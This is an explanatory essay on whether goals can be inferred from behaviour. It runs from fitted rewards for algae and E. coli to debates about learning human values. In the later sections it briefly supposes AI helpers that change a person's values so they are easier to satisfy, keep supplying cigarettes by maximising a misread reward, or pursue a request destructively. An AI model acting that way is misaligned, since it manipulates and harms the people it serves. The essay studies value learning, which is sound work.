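| Real cells | 0.027 | 0 |
| Rule, turning on the spot | 0.038 | at most 0.090 |
| Rule, drifting | 0.13 | at most 0.065 |
| Fitted reward, τ = 1 | 0.503 | 0.046 |
| Fitted reward, τ = 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.101 |

The last column shows how far one distribution of headings would have to shift to match another. Tang and colleagues give this distance between the fitted model and the real cells, and between the fitted model and each rule. The distance between a rule and the real cells cannot be larger than the sum of those two distances, so the table uses that sum as an upper limit.

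With τ = 1, the model matched the cells' headings well but tumbled about 19 times as often as real cells. Tang and colleagues then lowered τ to make the tumbling more realistic, but this worsened the match with the headings. After this change, the rule that turns on the spot did better than the model on both measures. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only four test tracks. The rule also uses the exact angle to the light, which isn't available to a real cell. Still, these results give no reason to prefer the goal description for its predictions.

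Tang and colleagues attribute the excess tumbling to drift, but their model would push the share of tumbles towards one half even without drift. A tumble leads to a random heading, and before each reading the cell also treats all headings as equally likely. The value of a tumble is therefore the average of the values of running after the different readings, so no reward can make running better than tumbling after every reading. If the four readings are equally common and running has values of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 after them, a tumble always has a value of 0.5. With τ = 1, the cell then tumbles 38%, 48%, 52% and 62% of the time after the respective readings. With τ = 0.007, it almost always runs after the first two readings and almost always tumbles after the other two, so the goal description amounts to a fixed rule with one action for each reading.

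### Noise or curiosity?

Tang and colleagues interpret tumbling as a way to gather information. Light directly ahead and light directly behind produce nearly the same reading, so a cell that cannot tell them apart can tumble and take another reading. This is plausible, but their data do not test it. They set λ to zero when fitting the reward because they could not otherwise have separated curiosity from it.

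In an invented example, a cell tumbles 3% of the time after a certain reading, and τ is 0.1. One explanation is that running earns 0.35 more reward than tumbling and the tumbles are random slips, since 1/(1 + e^3.5) is about 0.03. Another is that running earns 0.55 more reward but tumbling brings information worth 0.2. The net advantage of running is again 0.35, so both explanations predict the same behaviour.

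The same problem appears in the paper's own simulations, where a cell with a large curiosity weight tumbled 7 times in 2,000 steps, and so did a cell with no curiosity that made random slips.

The headings at which cells tumble could provide better evidence. If tumbling is noise, it should be equally common at every heading. If cells tumble because they are off course, it should be rarest when they face the light. If they tumble out of curiosity, to find out whether the light is in front or behind, it should be more common when they face the light or directly away from it. Researchers could first look for these patterns in the existing tracks. However, a reflex to tumble whenever both sensors are dark would produce much the same pattern as curiosity.

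The model also leaves out the main way these cells steer. *Phototaxis of Chlamydomonas arises from a tuned adaptive photoresponse* (Leptos, Chioccioli and colleagues, 2023) explains how a cell can turn towards light without tumbling. The cell spins about twice a second, and a patch of pigment called the eyespot blocks light coming from behind its light sensor. If the cell is swimming at an angle to the light, the sensor's signal rises and falls with each spin. The two flagella respond differently to these changes, which gradually turns the cell. Once it faces the light, the signal becomes steady and the cell keeps its course.

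Bennett and Golestanian (2014), in *A steering mechanism for phototaxis in Chlamydomonas*, noted that these cells run and tumble in the dark, but knew of no observations of them doing so while steering by light. In their model, noise causes the tumbles and light steers the cells. The model doesn't prove that noise causes tumbles in real cells. The University of Cambridge describes experiments in which cells turned sharply when their flagella beat out of step, and reports that the cells control the switch themselves. But Tang and colleagues allowed their simulated cells only to run straight or tumble, so those cells could steer only by tumbling.

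### Choosing between a reward and a reflex

A fair test would fit a reward and a reflex to the same tracks, using the same number of adjustable parameters for each. Researchers would then change the environment or the sensor and, without refitting either model, compare how well the two predict the new behaviour. Fitting the reward in several environments first would help. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 proof that a reward can carry over to new environments without being fully identified, provided the environments used for fitting differ enough in how actions lead from one state to another.

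Experiments with two lights show what such a test might look like. Raikwar, Al-Kassem and colleagues (2025), in *Phototactic Decision-Making by Micro-Algae*, shone two beams at cells that swim away from light. If the beams travel at angles of δ either side of a central line, and one is η times as bright as the other, the cells swim at an angle φ from that line towards the direction of the brighter beam, where

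tan φ = (η − 1)/(η + 1) × tan δ.

With δ = 30° and one beam three times as bright, φ is about 16°. The steering mechanism settles at this angle, which also minimises the average light on the front of the cell, so the goal and the mechanism predict the same direction.

The goal of minimising the light on the front of the cell and the steering model predict different paths when two equally bright beams come from nearly opposite directions. The goal would send every cell along the central line. In the experiment, some cells did this, while others swam away from one of the beams or switched between directions. Raikwar and colleagues measured the eyespots of 204 cells and found that many were some distance from the cell's midline. When they added this variation to their steering model, it reproduced all three behaviours. An observer could keep the goal as an explanation by saying that each cell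 minimises only the light it detects, but would need the steering model to work out what light the cell detects.

Any such test must also control for the cells' recent experience. *Phototaxis beyond turning* (2016) describes cells that circled the brightest spot tightly and later left it spontaneously. Their response to light weakened with repeated exposure, in step with a measure of their photosynthetic activity. A fixed reward for facing the light cannot explain this, but a goal of getting enough light for photosynthesis might, as might a mechanism through which photosynthesis affects steering. A model in *Short-term memory effects in the phototactic behavior of microalgae* (2023) predicts that a cell can respond differently to two identical 90-second periods of light. The cell Tang and colleagues imagined could not do this because it has no memory.

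Mutants without an eyespot are an especially good test of fitted rewards. Their transparent cell body acts as a lens and focuses light from behind onto the sensor, so mutants of a strain that normally swims towards light mostly swim away from it. A reward fitted to their tracks would probably favour facing away from light, and so predict that they swim directly away. Birwa, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of cell body lensing and phototaxis sign reversal in "eyeless" mutants*, instead predict from the steering mechanism that most will settle at an angle of about 41° to 48° to the beam. A few that start out almost facing the light should keep swimming towards it.

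Nobody has yet tracked individual mutants closely enough to check these predictions. Birwa and colleagues call the reversed behaviour "misguided positive phototaxis", which implies that the cell seeks light but mistakes where the light is. Someone who relied on the fitted reward to help the alga would keep it in the dark, even though it needs light for photosynthesis.

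## Whether failures on simple systems predict failure on humans

A method that would keep an alga in the dark has clearly gone wrong, but it might still work on people. *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment* assumes otherwise, since it asks anyone with a method for human values to try it on a few bacteria first. One can set out the argument behind it in five steps:

1. A person, like a bacterium, is a physical mechanism with limited computing power and no fully consistent preferences.
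2. To learn a person's values, a method needs a definition of what such a mechanism values, even in environments it has never met.
3. That definition should not depend on how complicated the mechanism is.
4. If a method cannot define a bacterium's values, its definition is therefore incomplete.
5. So the method will also fail on people, unless something about people makes up for the missing part.

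Most replies reject the third step or look for an exception under the fifth.

In episode 15 of AXRP (2022), a podcast on AI safety research, Wentworth gave a further reason to study bacteria. Biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information, modelling its surroundings and making decisions, but their equations describe only how the chemistry changes over time. Nobody knows how to derive the goals from those equations, and he sees the same gap in neural networks. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that a powerful AI may be more like an ideal agent than like a bacterium. Wentworth replied that theorists find out what an ideal agent is by looking at real ones. But he also expects people to be closer to the ideal than *E. coli* is. This weakens the inference from failure on bacteria to failure on humans, because a method that assumes a nearly ideal agent could fail on *E. coli* and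 do better on people.

### Choosing a wiser self

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that trouble inferring the goals of bacteria is weak evidence about how value learning would go for people, because people can help to work out their own values. If he were offered slightly modified versions of himself, he could try to pick the ones that best capture his real values. Those versions could choose still wiser ones, and so on. A bacterium cannot begin this process. Christiano granted that even for a person it might stall once the obvious improvements ran out, or end somewhere crazy.

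In effect, Christiano replaces the missing definition with a procedure, so a person's values are whatever the choices settle on. Wentworth conceded that *E. coli* is useless for reasoning directly about such procedures, but argued that anyone who lacks the tools to think about a single cell's values presumably also lacks the tools to tell whether the procedure ends up at human values. That is fair, but it is weaker than the claim behind the original test, since a procedure can work even if no one can show that it does.

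Another commenter, Gordon Seidoh Worley, doubted that people have such preferences at all, since "decision" and "preference" may be labels that we apply afterwards to a chain of causes, in people as in bacteria. This doesn't seem to remove the difference between the two, because a person who sees the menu will still give an answer, which a bacterium can't do, whatever we call the process.

It is harder to know whether to trust a person's answer. Suppose Alice, who ate donuts on her way to the Vegetarian Cafe, is offered several versions of herself and picks one that feels no temptation. Perhaps she values the cafe more, or perhaps she wants to look disciplined. Her choice is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners and rewards applies to it too. Trusting her considered choice over what she did on her walk is a normative assumption. Many people would accept it,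 but nobody has a comparable assumption to make about a bacterium.

### Asking people what they want

Rohin Shah listed three differences between our situation and the bacteria's. The people who build an AI will know that it exists, will have designed it, and can answer its questions. Wentworth accepted the first two differences. He rejected the third, arguing that a bacterium can also answer questions, for instance by swimming up one of two channels on a chip, and that bridging the communication gap is the AI's job in either case. Shah replied that designers can build a way to communicate into an AI, whereas with *E. coli* someone would first have to work out how it communicates.

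The chip helps Shah's case more than Wentworth's. With α-methyl-aspartate in one channel and glycerol in the other, the cells should favour the α-methyl-aspartate, which they can't eat. The experimenter can't tell them that it has no food value and test them again, as they easily could with people. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf, either because he wants anchovies or because he wants tuna and has misread the can. Someone could tell him what is in it and see whether he puts it back.

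People's answers are not always reliable. A commenter called Shmi objected that they are mostly rationalisations. Shah said they still contain useful information, and Shmi agreed, provided the AI can judge how reliable they are. Wentworth was more pessimistic on AXRP. When people tell him their favourite food is kale salad, he suspects they are describing how they would like to appear. People also leave things out. Someone who asks an AI how to make a rare material will not think to add that the AI must not cover the Earth in solar panels to power the process. So what people say gives an AI evidence that bacteria can't provide, but the AI still needs a model of how people turn their wishes into words, which is part of the planner.

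Even a sincere answer is about the speaker's own picture of the world. Wentworth points out that the world consisted of quantum fields long before anyone had a concept of them, so human values must be a function of the variables in people's models, not of quantum fields. The robot that wanted less blue in its imaginary grid of coloured cells raised the same difficulty. If someone asks an AI to keep a river healthy, the AI has to find what that person means by "river" and "healthy" in its own, much more detailed model.

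Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the test, added that people reason and plan in abstract terms and have theories about their own minds, and that designers can give an AI labelled examples or build in assumptions. Steiner also expected goals to explain more about people, because people reach the same kind of result through very different physical states. To get to dinner, a person may walk, drive or ring a friend for a lift, and no short rule about muscles covers all three. The rule "tumble later when the concentration has been rising" explains most of a cell's swimming. People meet Bennett's test, that a goal unites episodes no single mechanism covers, far better than thermostats do.

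### If bacteria have no values

Some commenters thought that the test has no right answer. mako yass wrote that a correct function for computing a system's desires should give no defined result for a bacterium, and suggested starting with simple software agents that do have utility functions. Vakus Drake also doubted that bacteria have values and considered mice instead, but thought that a mouse cares only about its own experiences, so the best way to satisfy it would be wireheading (stimulating its reward system directly). On this view, only cleverer, more social animals, such as crows and primates, would test anything relevant to people. Vakus Drake gave no evidence for the claim about mice.

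"Undefined" may well be the right output for a bacterium, but it counts in a method's favour only if the reason for it does not also apply to people. People's behaviour also follows from their chemistry, and their preferences are also inconsistent, so neither of those reasons is enough. A better reason might be that the bacterium never stops pursuing a useless attractant, but the method would then also have to give sensible results for newborn babies and people with severe dementia.

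Few of the methods tried so far can return "undefined". IRL fits a reward to almost any set of tracks, including an alga's, and on McGregor and colleagues' account every system has at least a trivial goal. If bacteria have no values, a method that reports detailed ones has failed, and it could make the same mistake with people by reading preferences into their habits and slips.

Participants in a similar discussion considered gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. One proposed rewarding an AI each time a glider moves forward. The values in that scheme come from the trainer, but people, unlike gliders, can supply the rewards themselves. Another participant came to accept the worm *C. elegans* as a demonstration, reasoning that a world full of well-fed worms would be a decent sign. The reward that Yamaguchi and colleagues fitted would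 fail this demonstration because it does not include food.

### One set of wants or several?

Steiner and Wentworth disagreed more deeply in 2019. Steiner, following Dennett, held that an *E. coli* has no single correct set of wants. Observers ascribe wants to it because this is convenient, and different descriptions have different advantages, with none clearly best. Steiner also argued that prediction is not a good way to choose between them. For example, treating Steiner as an agent gives some idea of what Steiner wants, but hardly helps to predict the words of Steiner's next comment.

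Wentworth thought that structure would narrow the choice, as it does when we describe a fluid by its density and momentum. If we leave out the density in some regions, the rest of the prediction fails. If we add finer statistics about the molecules' speeds, we may need further statistics to predict those. Wentworth expected to find a similar natural level at which people are agents with wants, with few alternatives close to it. Steiner expected several close alternatives. A person together with a phone is also fairly predictable, and so are systems slightly larger or smaller than a person.

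Steiner has kept to this view. In the dialogue *Humans aren't agents what then for value learning*, one speaker argues that we can model people as wanting different things, depending on the environment and how detailed the model is. *The AI is the model* adds that there is no one true level of abstraction. According to *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, inferring a person's values relies on choices such as which atoms belong to the person and what to do when the person says different things at different times. Mary Chernyshenko had raised the same problem about the microscope slide, asking whether the AI should satisfy each cell, the five cells as a population, or the whole ecosystem, and what would stop it from deciding that the important thing about human bodies is the worms in their guts.

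Wentworth's side of the argument grew into the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which disputes it, describes it as the claim that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same summaries of the world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one mind's concepts are sure to translate into another's. Two observers make the same predictions about a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but each explains them with a hidden variable of its own. Each variable has to account for everything that the two observations have in common. The first observer can be certain that its variable, Λ, is a function of the second observer's variable, whatever that may be, only if either observation alone is enough to work out Λ:

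Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

For example, two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so we can find it by measuring either one. Once we know the temperature, measuring the molecules in one region gives us no more information about those in the other. The condition is necessary because the second observer might use X₁ or X₂ as its hidden variable, and Λ must be a function of whichever it uses. It is sufficient because both observations contain Λ, so any variable that accounts for what they share must contain Λ too. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the theorem.

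Suppose a culture contains normal *E. coli* and mutants without the Tar receptor, and someone tracks each cell for a long time in one gradient of aspartate and then in another. Either track is enough to tell which kind of cell it is, and the kind accounts for what the two tracks share. One observer describes the difference as "wants aspartate" and another as "has a Tar receptor". For value learning, the theorem guarantees that the observers can translate between the two descriptions, but not that either of them has found a desire.

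The conditions also don't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Any one-to-one relabelling of Λ meets them, so "maximises this reward" and "minimises the negative of this reward" count as the same variable. Natural abstractions could therefore help an AI find what people mean by "river", but they don't resolve the ambiguity between planner and reward.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that such variables do not always exist, and they assume that both observers divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth adds that the theory identifies which information a good description should carry, but gives much less detail about how to represent it or what laws connect the variables. A commenter there objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, and so may not be natural for an AI. The evidence for convergence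 is better for everyday concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out most of the things that words could refer to.

In *Goodhart*, Steiner chooses among descriptions differently, dropping the idea of true values and comparing inferred values only with one another. An AI then misbehaves if, for example, it models people in ways they would not want. Steiner admits that this is circular, because the AI has to infer those wishes too. The approach may be good enough for people, but it does not help with bacteria, which have no view on how they should be described.

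### Values behind other values

Many of the things people care about never show in what they do. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx writes that he would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same. He can predict this because a scorpion threatens things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health.

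On this account, the value of an outcome is whatever it is worth in itself, plus the difference that the person expects it to make to other things they value. Suppose that Miriam puts the flu at −10 and expects a vaccination to cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth

(0.05 × −10) − (0.20 × −10) = 1.5

to her, even if she gets nothing from the jab itself. An observer using IRL might conclude from her visit to the clinic that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and a helper who believed this might keep offering her jabs. An observer who knew why she went would expect her to stop once the vaccine no longer worked.

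Attractants once led bacteria to food, roughly as a vaccine leads to health, but a bacterium has no model of this connection and keeps swimming toward the attractant when the food is gone. A person usually has such a model and can describe it, which is a strong reason to expect value learning to work better with people.

However, the paper goes too far in rejecting the claim that human values are irreducibly complex. Its best examples depend on health, which nearly everyone values. Its list of things people care about also includes free speech, the survival of tigers and Liverpool scoring, and it does not show that a small number of basic values would generate all of these. It also leaves open what an AI should do for someone who smokes in the false belief that it is harmless.

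We can guess what strangers want probably partly because we share the same kind of body and the same fears. An AI does not share these with us, just as a biologist does not share them with *E. coli*, so the AI would have to learn from human judgements what people take for granted about one another.

People are harder in other ways. The goals attributed to *E. coli* concern a few chemicals in a drop of water, while a powerful AI could bring about outcomes that nobody has faced. It would have to predict how people would value those outcomes, and the more it can do, the more of these predictions it has to make. People's values also change as they learn and grow older, and their biases vary from one situation to the next. An AI helper could change a person's values to ones that are easier to satisfy, which it could hardly do to a cell whose attractants are hardwired.

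### Reading reward from the brain

If behaviour is ambiguous, perhaps the reward can be found in the brain. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, review ways to do this. One way uses the dopamine signal for results that are better or worse than expected. In the usual model this error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward for moving from state s to state s′, γ is the discount factor and V is the total reward that the animal expects from each state. Mineault and colleagues suggest that researchers could work backwards from recorded errors to the reward without the full machinery of IRL.

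Rearranging the equation shows what else they would need:

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′).

Each guess about V gives a different reward. In the three-cell corridor, an agent that has finished learning gets exactly what it expects, so every error is zero. Those errors fit the true reward, a reward of zero everywhere, and any number of shaped rewards. Because the errors drive the learning, an observer who recorded them from the first day could reconstruct V if they also knew the animal's initial expectations and how fast it learned, but nobody has such a record for an adult human.

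Real rewards are also more complicated than the r in the equation. Mineault and colleagues note that they arise inside the brain, come from many drives at once, fade as a need is met and change over a lifetime. Neural recordings can add information about such rewards, as they have in songbirds. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and practises until it can match it, without any outside reward. Its dopamine neurons fire more when its own singing sounds better than expected, measured against the memorised song.

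Matching brain activity is not enough to identify what a brain is optimising. In one comparison, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted listeners' brain responses to podcasts equally well, even though the listeners spoke only English and so were presumably not translating German.

One commenter on the *E. coli* test, EulersApprentice, proposed reading a bacterium's values from its chemistry in a similar way. Researchers would list what each protein does, pick out the effects that ten or more proteins share, and treat conditions with many causes but few effects as the cell's final goals. Carbon dioxide might well qualify under that rule, since many reactions release it and few use it. A better thing to look for is the signal in brains that teaches an animal what to do next time, but nothing in the chemotaxis pathway is known to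 do this.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that all human motivation ultimately comes from fairly simple, inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* also makes this claim. Byrnes wants to understand the circuits behind our social and moral feelings, edit them and build them into AI. This would give an AI human-like drives, but the AI would still have to find out what a particular person wants. Even a perfect readout of that person's reward signal would not be enough to show this. A smoker who wishes to quit may get a strong signal from every cigarette, and a helper who maximised that signal would keep supplying cigarettes, like the helper who keeps giving a bacterium serine.

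### Which failures should carry over

A failure on a simple system should also occur with humans if its cause does not depend on the system's simplicity and nothing humans can do removes it.

| Failure on a simple system | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One policy fits many pairs of planner and reward | Yes | The argument covers any policy, and what people say is part of theirs |
| A reward fitted in one environment misleads in another | Yes | An AI will also meet situations in which nobody has seen people choose |
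| The method that best predicts moves infers a nearly worthless reward | Yes | Good predictions do not show that high numbers stand for good outcomes |
| An observer mistakes a limitation for a goal, as with a cell's overflow of waste | Yes | Biases and lapses of attention can look like preferences too |
| A short mechanical rule predicts as well as a goal | No | No short rule covers the many ways in which people reach the same end |
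| Nothing shows whether the goal is the sensor reading or the thing outside | Mostly not | People have many senses and can say which they would choose if the two came apart |
| The system never corrects an apparent mistake | Mostly not | People often change course when they learn that something does not get them what they want |
| Too few recordings to choose between models | No | People leave far more evidence |

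The failures marked "yes" are evidence against learning values from behaviour without assumptions about how people choose, but they are much weaker evidence against a method that makes such assumptions explicit and lets people object to the results.

"Mostly not" allows for unclear cases. A smoker who knows the risks and carries on may be failing to correct a mistake, or may think smoking is worth it. Unlike the bacterium, the smoker can tell us which, but the answer may change over the course of a day.
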